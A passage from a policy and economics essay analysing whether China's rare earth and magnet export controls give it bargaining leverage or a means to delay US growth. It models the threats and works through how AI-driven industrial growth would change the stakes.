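Some of these concessions are smaller than they look. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that exporters must still apply for a licence to supply the 16 American entities, so China has replaced a ban with case-by-case approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) likewise delays the US subsidiaries rule without repealing it.

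The truce mostly covers later escalations, and neither side suspended its most damaging control. China kept the April 2025 licences for dysprosium, terbium and their magnets, and the United States kept its restrictions on the best AI chips. The truce has still been fairly durable. FDD declared the pause over in June 2026, when China listed the two American rare earth companies, but both governments later extended it.

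### Whether chips were traded for minerals

American officials have openly linked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in China to minerals. In July 2025, after Washington said it would allow those sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described the H20 as leverage in negotiations, although he had denied in June that the government was exchanging chips for rare earths. Officials also said they wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so minerals may not have been the deciding reason.

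Both governments' announcements also document a swap in which the United States suspended the subsidiaries rule and China suspended its October controls. The subsidiaries rule limited which companies could buy American technology, not how powerful a chip China could have.

The link between the H200 decision and the truce is an inference. Trump announced the decision less than six weeks after Busan, on condition that the US government receive 25% of the revenue. He may have wanted to protect the truce, but Nvidia's lobbying and the government's share of the revenue may also have influenced him.

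In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, which casts doubt on how badly China wanted the chip. They may have wanted to protect Huawei's market or to hold out for better chips. Either way, the United States got less for allowing H20 sales than it would have from a buyer desperate for chips.

The events of November 2026 suggest that chips and minerals are only loosely linked. The United States announced the remote access rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted but named none (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The summit left the disputes over AI chips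 and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

China extended the pause on its gallium and germanium ban, which would soon have expired, although it could have retaliated by letting the pause lapse. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes the extension as an effort to avoid escalation and says the two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. China may be saving its response for that meeting, or for January, when the pauses run out.

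### A simple model of a threat

Suppose one country (the holder) threatens to cut off a material unless another (the target) makes a concession. Five quantities matter:

- **L** is what the target loses if supply stops.
- **C** is what the concession costs the target.
- **V** is what the concession is worth to the holder.
- **H** is what the holder loses by carrying out the threat, including retaliation.
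- **E** is the future leverage the holder loses because the target looks for other suppliers.

The target gives way if L is greater than C and it believes the holder could bear H. If the holder expects the target to give way, the threat is worth making when V is greater than E. Clayton and colleagues build their theory on a version of the condition for giving way, which they call a participation constraint. Under this constraint, a target won't comply if complying would harm it more than losing access would.

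This explains fairly well what China has and hasn't obtained. Car plants were closing in the spring of 2025, so L was large. Washington gave up comparatively little by cutting tariffs or allowing sales of an older chip. But it treats the best AI chips as a matter of national security, which makes C much larger, and the same threat to carmakers hasn't been enough to get Washington to allow their sale to China.

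L rises steeply as the holder approaches a monopoly. Clayton and colleagues point out that the difference between controlling 95% and 85% of an input is large, because the extra 10% gives a medium-sized target somewhere else to buy. The table illustrates the effect using the standard formula for output with a constant elasticity of substitution. It assumes that the input makes up 0.1% of costs and that the target keeps all its supplies from everyone except the holder.

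| Holder's share of the target's supply | Output lost if elasticity is 0.25 | Output lost if elasticity is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52% | 89% |
| 85% | 8% | 68% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 16% |

The first ten points of diversification remove most of the threat if the elasticity is 0.25. If it is 0.1, they leave more than two thirds of output exposed, and diversification has to go much further. BOFIT reports that in June 2026 the G7 countries agreed that by 2030 no single country outside the group should control more than 60% of the supply of rare earths and permanent magnets. Meeting that target would leave China with a weak threat if users can adapt moderately well, but a serious one if they can't.

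In the theory, a dominant country gains by accepting rules that limit its own coercion, because other countries then feel safe enough to keep buying from it and are slower to diversify. It also gains from selling cheaply, which makes alternatives less attractive. China sells cheaply at home, but its two-month pauses are nearly the opposite of a binding promise.

Only one country can make threats in the model of Clayton and colleagues, which is a large gap here because China and the United States can each threaten the other. American retaliation therefore has to enter the model through H, which depends on what Washington hasn't already cut off.

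### When a holder would cut supply for good

A holder that wants to delay its rival compares different things. Let D be the value of the delay and B the value of all the concessions the holder could still win by keeping its threat in reserve. A permanent cutoff makes sense if:

D > H + B

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose bargaining brings China concessions worth 10 a year, a cutoff would lose it 30 through retaliation, and delaying the United States is worth 60. If China expects its leverage to last eight more years, the concessions it would give up (B) are worth 80. Its total loss would be 110, so the cutoff isn't worthwhile. If it expects the race to be over in two years, B is only 20 and the total loss is 50, so the cutoff is worthwhile. In general, a government has little reason to save its leverage for a time when it expects to have lost already.

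The belief that a race is nearly over could therefore end the bargaining even if nothing about minerals had changed. Successful diversification could also end it. If Chinese officials thought that new refineries would make their threat useless by the early 2030s, B would shrink, and they would have more reason to cut off supplies while doing so would still cause harm.

The United States has already set a partial precedent for using export controls to delay a rival. Morrison Foerster describes the aim of the chip controls since 2022 as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier AI. Washington adopted these controls in peacetime, when it expected to keep trading with China. Those who expect China to do the same with magnets can reasonably ask why Beijing would show more restraint. But Washington later included the H20 in a trade deal, and the H200 followed,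 so a control meant to delay a rival can later be traded away.

People who expect bargaining to continue have a good reply based on H. A permanent cutoff of magnets would hurt Europe, Japan and South Korea as well as the United States, and might persuade them to jointly impose restrictions that Washington can't impose alone. The Netherlands could stop servicing ASML's machines, and Japan could stop selling photoresist. China's chip plants would start to fail within months, just when China most needed chips. China could try to prevent this by cutting off only the United States, but the allies might resell magnets to American buyers, and China has already tightened its controls on exports to Japan.

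This deterrent is strongest if the allies hold something back. Each time the United States restricts another chip or route to computing power, it slows China somewhat but has less left to threaten to withhold. If it had cut off everything useful, China would risk little by cutting off magnets. American officials may still be right to tighten the chip controls, because the delay to Chinese AI could be worth more than the lost deterrent. But they can't withhold chips to slow China and also offer the same chips as a reward for continued magnet exports.

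China also doesn't have to choose openly between bargaining and delay. Camba (2025) argues that regulation, unlike an embargo, lets Beijing shape how other countries and firms adapt. China could use licences to supply carmakers, whose closures make headlines, while keeping a new magnet plant or a robot maker short of materials. The United States would then have to decide whether a few slow licence applications justified breaking a truce that most of its companies liked.

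### Telling deterrence from delay

Deterrence here means holding a cutoff in reserve to stop a rival from doing something. It only works if the rival knows about the threat and expects supplies to continue if it complies. A government that mainly wants to delay a rival doesn't need to announce anything and has no reason to reward good behaviour. In one respect, China's conduct has become more suited to deterrence, because it now publishes its rules. Henry Farrell recalls in his newsletter Programmable Mutter that China used to rely on unexplained blockages, which led some observers to doubt that it had imposed systematic restrictions at all.

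China's treatment of particular companies after Washington makes a concession is better evidence of whether it seeks deterrence or delay. Magnet exports recovered after the deals of 2025, which fits deterrence. The yttrium shortage continued through the truce, and listing MP Materials made it harder for the United States to build its own supply, which fits delay better. A record of licence applications by industry, showing how long each took and whether China approved it, would be much more informative than total exports. If robot makers, chip-equipment suppliers and new refineries waited far longer than carmakers even after American concessions, China would probably be trying to slow them down.

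A government planning a permanent cutoff would first want to limit the damage from retaliation by stockpiling spare parts for ASML machines, qualifying Chinese photoresist and moving money out of reach of American sanctions. China has reasons to do all of this anyway, so a sudden acceleration would be stronger evidence of a planned cutoff than the activity alone.

The first useful test comes early in 2027. China's pauses run out on 10 and 27 January, and data centres serving Chinese companies need their American licences by mid-February. If Washington loosened the remote access rule and China then sped up licences for dysprosium and yttrium, including for chip-equipment and robot makers, that would be good evidence of bargaining. If instead only the carmakers got their magnets faster, delay would be the better explanation.

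## Whether faster growth strengthens or weakens the leverage

Fast growth would increase the output lost to each month of delay, but it might also shorten the delays. The outcome depends on how long a country takes to replace Chinese supply compared with how long its output takes to double. Growth would probably strengthen China's leverage at first, because robot factories can multiply sooner than separation plants can. It would probably weaken that leverage once rivals had their own plants.

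### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder has made the most detailed estimate so far and explains the method in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts. Binder starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry owns and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief used it to predict American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

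Binder supposes that robots and AI do all the work and that every industry keeps its 2017 methods. If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, an economy can use its output in only three ways:

Output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

In symbols, x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of output, table A shows what each industry uses up, table D shows what it has to replace, and table B shows what it has to own. The growth rate g that solves the equation is the fastest the whole economy can expand without running short of anything.

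In a one-industry version with invented numbers, a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs and needs 60 cents' worth of machines and buildings, a tenth of which wear out each year. After inputs and replacements, 44 cents remain for new capital. Dividing 44 by 60 gives a growth rate of 0.73 a year, so output doubles in ln(2)/0.73, or about 0.95 years.

Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries. The table gives the results for factories that run day and night, with stops for maintenance.

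| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Plus doubled mining and fossil fuel costs | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Plus time to build and install things | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These rates apply only after the economy has changed what it makes. Machinery is 1.1% of American output today and would be about 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Binder expects the change to take several years. The first doubling of electricity generation would be slow, but the second would take only about two years.

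Forethought reached a similar figure with a cruder method. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their physical capital each year, which implies a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI could cut that to a year or less.

Both estimates describe what full automation would allow rather than what will happen. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

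### Why the model can't show the effect of a cutoff

Binder considers whether minerals would run short. Mining is such a small part of output that growth continues even if mining becomes much more expensive. In one test, Binder assumes a 20-fold increase in the capital needed to mine iron, gold, silver and other ores, which presumably include rare earths. The growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.64.

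Binder identifies dysprosium as the scarcest rare earth. The proposed answer is to mine enough mixed rare earths to supply it and store or discard the rest, which means processing 50 to 100 times the mass of the dysprosium. At 57 g per robot, a million robots would need roughly 3,000 to 6,000 tonnes of mixed rare earths. That ratio applies to clay deposits, which China and Myanmar dominate. With ore like that at Mountain Pass, the same robots would need about 67,000 tonnes, or a sixth of what the world mined in 2024. A desperate government could perhaps do that, but it would need an enormous separation plant.

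So the calculation supports only the claim that the world has enough dysprosium and can afford to extract it. It doesn't cover what happens to a country that lacks the plants.

The model has no foreign trade, but it doesn't represent a country under embargo, because the American tables count imported inputs together with domestic ones. A motor factory that bought Chinese magnets in 2017 appears in the tables as a buyer of metal goods, and the model assumes that American plants can make those goods. In Binder's model of the transition to fast growth, existing trade continues, so Chinese magnets would keep arriving at today's rate.

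The industry categories are also too broad to isolate magnet production. In the 2017 industrial classification, as listed by Ask Kodiak, permanent magnets share a category with ironing boards, hair curlers, safes and steel wool, so a country with many ironing board factories and no magnet plants would appear well supplied with magnets.

The model allows no substitution, so giving magnets their own row in the tables wouldn't solve the problem. In the model, if every motor needs a magnet and the country has no magnet plant, motor production stops until the country builds one. The model therefore predicts either no damage or a complete halt, depending on how finely the tables divide the metal industry. The real damage would depend on the elasticity of substitution, which the tables don't contain.

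In another of Binder's tests, robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, and the economy's doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Binder's later article calls the effect of such an increase insignificant, which seems to understate it, since each doubling takes seven months longer. But a robot with heavier ferrite motors would cost far less than ten times as much as one with NdFeB magnets. If ferrite robots can do the work, a magnet cutoff would barely change the long-run growth rate, though redesigning the robots could still delay the target.

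Magnet plants are unlikely to limit growth for long once a country has some, so the danger to the target is the wait for the first ones. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later calculates payback times, meaning how long a sector's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. A sector with a long payback time holds back the whole economy, but refineries and magnet plants are cheap compared with what depends on them.

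### How speed could help China

By the earlier delay formula, the loss is 1 − 2^(−d/T), where d is the number of years growth stops and T is the doubling time in years. The loss rises steeply as growth speeds up.

| Delay | Doubling time 10 years | 4 years | 1 year | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 8% | 29% | 50% |
| 1 year | 7% | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 years | 13% | 29% | 75% | 94% |
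| 3 years | 19% | 41% | 88% | 98% |

A cutoff that only slows growth does less damage than one that stops it. If output doubles every two years under the cutoff instead of every year, a two-year cutoff sets output back as much as a one-year standstill.

When supplies return, the target grows as fast as before but remains behind where it would have been. If growth keeps accelerating, the same delay sets the target back further. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles.

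Fast growth also uses up stocks sooner. A stockpile worth S years of today's use lasts for:

Time = T × log₂(1 + S × ln(2)/T)

| Stockpile, in years of today's use | If use stays flat | If use doubles every 4 years | If use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 21 months | 15 months |
| 5 | 60 months | 43 months | 26 months |

Rearranging the formula gives the stock a country needs to last until a new refinery opens. If an emergency refinery takes three years to build and use doubles every year, the country needs a stock equal to about ten years of use at today's rate, compared with about four years if use doubles every four years.

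The refinery also has to be much larger than present demand requires. If demand doubles every year, a plant that was big enough when construction began would meet only an eighth of demand when it opened three years later. A government could order eight plants at once, but they would need furnaces and presses that few firms outside China make. Binder expects investors in an early boom to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, so the plants would have to compete with robot factories for both.

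Demand for magnets could rise even before total output does, because the economy would be shifting from services towards machinery, and machines contain motors. An economy that had grown by only 10% might need several times as many magnets.

### How speed could help the target

Stockpiling looks much more practical for robots than for the economy as a whole, because robots use so little material today. Suppose a country makes a million humanoids a year when the cutoff begins and doubles production every year. Over three years it would build about 10 million, and the dysprosium for them, as solid metal, would take up about as much space as one 40-foot shipping container. A government that started buying several years ahead might collect that much if China's licensing officials allowed the exports.

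The target could also pay extraordinary prices. Binder values the work of one humanoid, running almost constantly, at about $260,000 a year and assumes that the robot costs $30,000 to make. If 57 g of dysprosium were the only thing missing, the owner could pay $4,000 a gram for it and still recover the cost of both the robot and the dysprosium in a year. The highest price in the 2011 panic was about $2.40 a gram. At $4,000 a gram, 20 kg of dysprosium, which would fit in a suitcase, would be worth $80 million.

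Prices this high would weaken most export controls. Smugglers would have a strong reason to bribe officials, and scrap dealers would take apart old cars and wind turbines for their magnets. Prices would fall as robots multiplied and their work became cheaper, so the incentive would be greatest at the start, when the metal was most needed. But magnet makers would still need plants to use the smuggled metal, and smuggling probably couldn't supply hundreds of tonnes a year for long.

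Tom Davidson of Forethought has discussed a similar problem with chip suppliers. In the forum debate on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a critic argued that a country with a large lead in AI could outgrow everyone else unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Even an embargo might fail, depending on how much manufacturing and raw material a robot economy needs to start. Davidson replied that existing companies could bargain for a large share of the gains. ASML, for example, could wait six months and deal with the country in second place.

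The critic answered that a company with superintelligent AI could get around ASML by buying it, hacking it or hiring its suppliers. The critic argued that suppliers of robots, manufacturing and raw materials would be even easier to get around, because they are less monopolistic and would struggle to coordinate. That may be true of copper or steel, but it describes dysprosium poorly, because one government already licenses the exports of nearly all the refiners.

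Software could help the target country more directly if it produced goods that other countries wanted. The critic imagines the leading country selling medicines, games and software to pay for minerals. Neutral countries might then resell Chinese magnets despite the risk of losing their own supply. To prevent this, China would have to offer them something equally good or frighten them.

### How much AI could shorten the rebuilding

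AI would have to shorten the work of building refineries and magnet plants, which involves a good deal more than design. The work divides roughly like this:

| Task | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a separation circuit | Calculations and the choice of extractant | Measuring how the actual ore solution behaves |
| Starting the circuit | Finding faults and choosing adjustments | Waiting for each change to work through the tanks |
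| Making furnaces and presses | Drawings and control software | Machining and testing the first ones |
| Finding a sintering schedule | Choosing which trials to run | Furnace time, though many trials can run at once |
| Approving a magnet | Predicting how it will fail | Running hot motors long enough to see it weaken |
| Opening a clay mine | Surveys and permit applications | Washing the rare earths out of the ground |

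Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could put up most industrial buildings in three to six months. Doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than now, and Forethought expects building that fast to cost far more.

AI already does much of the intellectual part of technical work in other fields. Binder points out that it has begun to solve long-standing mathematical problems with original proofs, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. A system that can do this could probably design a separation circuit or a ferrite motor if it had good measurements.

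The British company Materials Nexus announced in 2024 that it had used AI to design a magnet without rare earths in about three months, and academic partners made and tested samples. In 2025, researchers at the University of New Hampshire used AI to collect published data on about 67,000 magnetic materials and identified 25 compounds that should stay magnetic at high temperatures. A motor magnet must also resist the motor's opposing magnetic field and be cheap to manufacture in large pieces. Both results offer useful candidates to try, but neither is evidence that a robot maker could replace NdFeB within a year.

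Results from companies have been weaker. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Checking In on the AI Revolution* (2026) cites a 2025 MIT study in which 95% of companies running pilot projects with generative AI had yet to see a measurable effect on their business. Workers found the tools inflexible and hard to fit into existing processes. The few companies that rebuilt their working methods around the tools did better. The study covered all kinds of companies, and AI has improved a great deal since, so it is weak evidence about a separation plant designed for AI from the start. But it does suggest that giving engineers a better AI assistant won't, by itself, make an existing refinery much faster.

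Tonnes of output are a better test than designs of whether AI is speeding up refining. At MP Materials, the slow part was getting a finished separation plant to run well. If AI were shortening the time it takes to learn how to do that, the next refineries should reach full output much sooner.

Even a large improvement might not be enough if some of the work can't go faster. Suppose an emergency refinery takes three years today, and one of those years consists of physical waiting and testing that AI can't shorten. (The split is a guess.)

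1. With a doubling time of ten years and no help from AI, the three-year delay costs the target 19% of its output.
2. With a doubling time of four years and AI halving the other two years of work, the delay is two years and costs 29%.
3. With a doubling time of one year and AI doing the other work ten times as fast, the delay is 1.2 years and costs 56%.

AI more than halves the delay in the third case, but the loss is still three times as large as in the first. The target would have to open its refinery in less than four months to bring the loss back to 19%. This is the best reason to think that fast growth favours China, at least while its rivals lack plants. The argument would fail if ferrite motors or a stockpile let robot production continue during those months, because d measures how long growth stops, not how long the refinery takes to open.

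### When a cutoff would do the most damage

At today's pace, with output doubling roughly every 30 years, a cutoff that stopped growth for three years would leave the target's output only about 7% lower than it would otherwise have been. It would also give the target time to finish its own plants before any industrial explosion began. A government that wanted to slow a rival in the race would therefore waste its leverage by imposing a cutoff now.

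A cutoff just after robots became good enough to replace most manual workers would do less immediate damage than expected, because precision gears, machine tools and electricity would probably be scarcer than magnets. Current dysprosium supply outside China would be enough for about a million humanoid robots a year, and a stockpile could cover some of the growth beyond that.

The most dangerous period begins when robot makers outside China pass that limit and ends when new refineries catch up. If MP Materials and Lynas meet their plans, the limit rises to 4 or 5 million robots a year by about 2030. If robot production doubles every year, that postpones the shortage by about two years, which is close to the time it takes to build an emergency magnet plant. A government might avoid the worst of the shortage by ordering its plants when it first sees robot production take off, but waiting for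 the cutoff would be too late.

Later in an industrial explosion, the refineries that exist today would matter much less. All the heavy rare earths sold in 2024 would be enough for about 82 million humanoids a year, if nobody else used any. If production started at 10 million humanoids a year and doubled annually, it would pass that limit within four years. China would then have to build new refineries too. It would still have the more experienced engineers and the firms that make the equipment, but its present share of output would be a poor guide to who could expand fastest.

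If the target had built its own plants by then, it would lose very little from a cutoff. But if it had kept buying from China because Chinese magnets were cheaper, it could lose half its output or more in a six-month interruption.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a reason why a fast-growing country might accept even severe disruption. In its example, the United States suddenly ends trade after developing AGI, and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. Recovery takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 16 years if output doubles every ten years but only 19 months if it doubles every year. But the example assumes that every country suffers the same fall. If China cut off magnets and kept growing, the target could regain its old output in 19 months and still be far behind China.

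### Whether China's own growth matters more

A delay gives China a single gain, while a difference in growth rates keeps adding up. Suppose the target's output doubles every year and China delays it by one year, so China doubles its relative size. If China's own doubling time is 15 months, perhaps because it lacks chips, the target makes up the lost ground in five years. If China's doubling time is two years, the target needs only two. In general:

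Time to catch up = d / (1 − T_target/T_China)

The formula applies only if China grows more slowly than its rival. If both grow at the same speed, China's advantage lasts. If China grows faster, the delay adds to a lead it would have gained anyway.

Investment could have as large an effect as a cutoff. Binder compares two countries of equal size in which capital can grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second, roughly the same lead it would have gained by stopping its rival's growth for a year. A government that can hold down consumption may therefore have a more reliable advantage than one that can withhold dysprosium.

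The size of a trading bloc also matters if growth accelerates as economies get bigger. Forethought argues that a bloc with more than half of world output could then outgrow everyone else without trading with them, and it estimates that the United States and its allies already produce more than half. A magnet cutoff that brought Europe and Japan closer to the United States could leave China facing a larger, faster-growing bloc. Forethought's main doubt is whether countries that fell behind would catch up by copying technology, which would help a delayed country as much as any other.

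A cutoff would probably decide the race only if the two sides were close and a year or two's advantage was enough to settle it, for instance through a military lead the target couldn't reverse. In a race that lasted a decade, access to chips, the rate of investment and the number of allies would matter more.

### What would settle the question

An economist could remove some of the uncertainty by adapting Binder's model. It would need individual rows for separated rare earths, magnets and motors, separate columns for imports from China, and an elasticity of substitution for each use. Simulating a loss of Chinese supply in different years would show how long growth slowed and by how much. If robot production fell by less than a tenth in the worst year, magnets would provide little leverage in a fast industrial race.

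How much AI shortens a real project is harder to measure. A government could pay two experienced companies to build similar heavy rare earth circuits, one with ordinary engineering and one with AI in charge of design, purchasing and operation. It would then compare how long each took from the decision to build until the circuit had run at full output for three months. If the AI-run project took a year and the other took three, fast growth might do the target little harm until the doubling time approached a year. If both spent most of their time waiting for furnaces to arrive and tanks to settle, China's leverage would increase as growth sped up.
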